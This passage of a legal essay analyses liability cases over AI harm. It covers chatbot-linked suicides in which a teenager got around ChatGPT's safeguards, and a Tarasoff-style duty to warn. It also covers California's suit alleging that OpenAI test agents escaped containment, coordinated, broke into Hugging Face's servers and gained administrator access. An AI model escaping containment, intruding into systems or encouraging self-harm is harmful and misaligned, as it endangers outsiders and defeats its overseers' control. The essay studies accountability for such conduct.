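In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, including negligence. The judge treated the app as a product where Garcia complained about its design, but not where she complained about ideas or expression. The judge was not prepared to accept the company's argument that the chatbot's words were protected speech at that early stage, but did let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech.

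At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling didn't establish that the chatbot caused the boy's death. The case settled in January 2026, before a jury could decide the question or an appeals court could review the judge's reasoning. Other courts may find the ruling persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

Adam Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August, in *Raine v. OpenAI*. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a note. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI argued that his own "misuse" of ChatGPT had at least partly caused his death. It said that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, that he had got around its safeguards in breach of the terms of use, and that he had been suicidal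 for years before he used it.

In its answer, which states its position and is not evidence, OpenAI treats Raine's evasion of the safeguards much as another company might treat a criminal's jailbreak. That comparison is difficult for OpenAI because the safeguards were meant to protect distressed teenagers, among others. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. If it knew this before it released the model, the parents can point to a known flaw that closely matches the harm they allege. Otherwise, they would have to show that reasonable testing would have revealed the flaw.

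Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the complaint has ten counts, including negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state wants damages, an injunction and up to $10,000 for each violation of its consumer protection law. It also wants the court to rule that OpenAI breached a duty of care to the state's consumers, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that the company knowingly released ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings.

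These are all allegations. But a state's case is easier than the Raines' in one respect, because a state can win a consumer deception claim without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot by November 2026. In October, OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

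### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It is the main reason people usually can't sue a social network over another user's post.

Section 230 protects online services from liability for content that someone else provides, and it fits AI models poorly because nobody else wrote the model's answer. A developer could argue that the answer comes from other people's text in the training data and the user's prompt, but the protection doesn't cover content that a company helped create. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court denied protection to a website that had materially contributed to making its users' content unlawful. A model that turns a short request into working attack code contributes far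 more than that website did. The developer's argument is stronger when the model merely quotes a web page.

Victims can also base their claim on a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of two young men killed in a car crash blamed a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 didn't bar their claim, because it concerned the company's own design. A claim that a developer left out an available fix is similar. Character Technologies didn't rely on Section 230 when it asked the judge to dismiss Garcia's case.

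The free-speech defence is stronger when the harm comes from information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable. It reasoned that product liability law covers physical objects, not the ideas in a book, and that publishers have no duty to check their authors' facts. A developer could make the same argument about a chatbot's bad medical advice, although the developer made the system that composed the advice, while the publisher in *Winter* only printed someone else's work.

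Publishers can lose this protection if they mean to help criminals. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed victims' families to sue the publisher of a murder manual that a contract killer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to assist criminals. A developer that releases a model with a known jailbreak doesn't intend anyone to use the jailbreak. If courts treated the instructions a model gives as the developer's speech and required intent, knowing about the flaw wouldn't be enough to make the developer liable.

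Neither defence is likely to help developers much when an AI agent does the harm itself. Breaking into a bank's computers is not publishing, and nobody has a free-speech right to do it. Developers therefore have a stronger case when a person reads dangerous text and decides to act on it than when the model carries out the attack.

### A duty to protect or warn

Sometimes the developer knows about a dangerous person as well as a dangerous flaw. The usual model for a duty in this situation is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told his therapists at a university hospital that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who questioned and released him. He later murdered her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable care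 to protect that person.

According to Lior, 29 states now require therapists to protect or warn potential victims, and another 17 permit them to. Lior thinks a similar duty might in one way suit AI companies better than therapists, because the companies' promises of confidentiality are weaker than the strict one a therapist breaks by giving a warning.

A mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026 prompted the proposal. Nine people died, including the attacker. OpenAI had suspended her account eight months earlier. Its staff had discussed whether to tell the authorities and decided against it because they saw no evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm. Even if a court recognised a duty to warn, the victims' families would have to show that a warning would probably have prevented the shooting. In *Tarasoff* itself, the police received a warning about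 the man but released him.

Lior also discusses *Gavalas v. Google*, which a father filed in March 2026 after his son's suicide. He alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content and that the company never restricted it. In another case, a woman identified as Jane Doe alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who was stalking her. Police had arrested him on charges including bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that she sued for negligence, defective design and failure to warn. In her *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction* (2026), she asked a San Francisco court for an emergency order against OpenAI, with a hearing due on 13 April. Unlike the Raine and Gavalas families, Doe is suing over what a user did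 to her, so her case is closer to that of the outsiders in the launch example.

The main objection to such a duty is that violence is very hard to predict. Suppose a company has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning serious violence. Its monitoring catches 90 of them and wrongly flags only one in every 1,000 other users. Even a system this accurate would flag about 100,000 harmless people, or roughly 1,100 for every dangerous person it caught. If the company reported them all, the police would learn very little and many people would face questions over a short story or an angry joke.

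Lior would therefore start with a narrow duty covering only conversations that automated systems have flagged. The company could meet it by restricting the account, for example, and would contact the authorities only in extreme cases. Lior admits that a broad duty might tempt companies to stop monitoring, but expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as an excuse.

In the launch example, this duty would matter only if the company noticed the attacker. If it detected someone using the jailbreak to probe a particular bank's systems, the potential victim would be as identifiable as Tarasoff was, and the company could block the account and call the bank within minutes. Those steps would cost almost nothing compared with the $8 million fix, but they wouldn't replace it, because the company may miss the attack and can't monitor what people do with published weights.

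### California v. OpenAI

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped the environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and reached the public internet. They then attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. According to Boone, OpenAI said the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, which involved some 17,600 separate actions.

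Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that the agents accessed five customer datasets, but that the company found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets or hosted applications. The damage was therefore small for an attack of this scale.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was predictable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable weaknesses. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards in these tests that it uses in its public products. It also alleges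 that, in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

The state alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked databases of widely used code and a foreign government's health records, and that they gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. OpenAI allegedly admitted to more than 80 losses of control but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them, according to Xinhua. The company may have judged many of the others too minor to publish, so the difference alone doesn't prove concealment. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

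The first of California's two legal claims is under its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, and the state alleges that these assurances were misleading. For this claim, the state doesn't need to prove that any particular weakness caused the attack.

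The second claim is public nuisance, which means interfering with a right a community shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet. What OpenAI knew may be important to this claim. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld a public nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, because there was evidence that they actually knew of the danger. OpenAI promoted nothing comparable, but it knew what its models could do, and the incidents before July may show what it knew about its test environments.

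The state wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices and remove the danger. It also wants the company to return money it obtained improperly and surrender any profits from the violations. It is seeking penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. Together they would owe up to $400,000 if the court counts each of 80 incidents as a violation, or up to $88 million if it counts each of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face. California courts can also count each misleading statement as a violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

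OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He added that the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

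Pusateri is right that the problem isn't limited to OpenAI. Four days before California sued, four nonprofits filed a case in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents involving more than one company's models, including a false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. The nonprofits argue that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems. This is general knowledge of a danger, like knowing that every model has some jailbreak. California's case is more specific, because the state can point to particular test environments and to warnings that OpenAI allegedly missed.

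But a problem that every developer shares is a weak defence, as *The T.J. Hooper* showed. A developer can keep hacking tests off the public internet without solving alignment. A court would ask whether better isolation and monitoring were available in July, what they would have cost, and whether OpenAI had promised to use them. Headwaters Wire reports that the state accuses the company of failing to carry out the continuous monitoring described in its safety policy.

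### A duty that starts before release

The attack on Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's internal testing, so neither a ban on releasing models with known flaws nor a duty that began at public release would have applied. Most product law doesn't cover a company's internal use of a model either. The agents were also running without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public models.

Ordinary negligence law covers testing, but Hugging Face might recover little under it if its losses were purely financial. Some newer statutes also apply to companies' internal use of models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from that use, but an intrusion that exposed five datasets falls far below the law's definition of a catastrophe.

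A better rule would start the duty when a model can first affect outsiders, whether through a public launch or a test environment with a route to the internet. Suppose the company in the launch example plans to run its hacking tests a month before launch, with the safeguards off, and its engineers have already reported a gap in the network meant to contain the agents. The $8 million jailbreak fix is irrelevant to these tests. The company should close the gap or postpone the tests. If it does neither, the engineers' report should count against it just as a report of a jailbreak would at launch.

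Developers could object that a duty covering internal work would discourage the dangerous tests that reveal flaws. That is a good reason not to make them liable for what a model does inside a sealed environment, where it can't hurt anyone else, but it doesn't excuse them if the environment fails to contain the model. The law similarly expects biologists who study dangerous viruses to work in secure laboratories.
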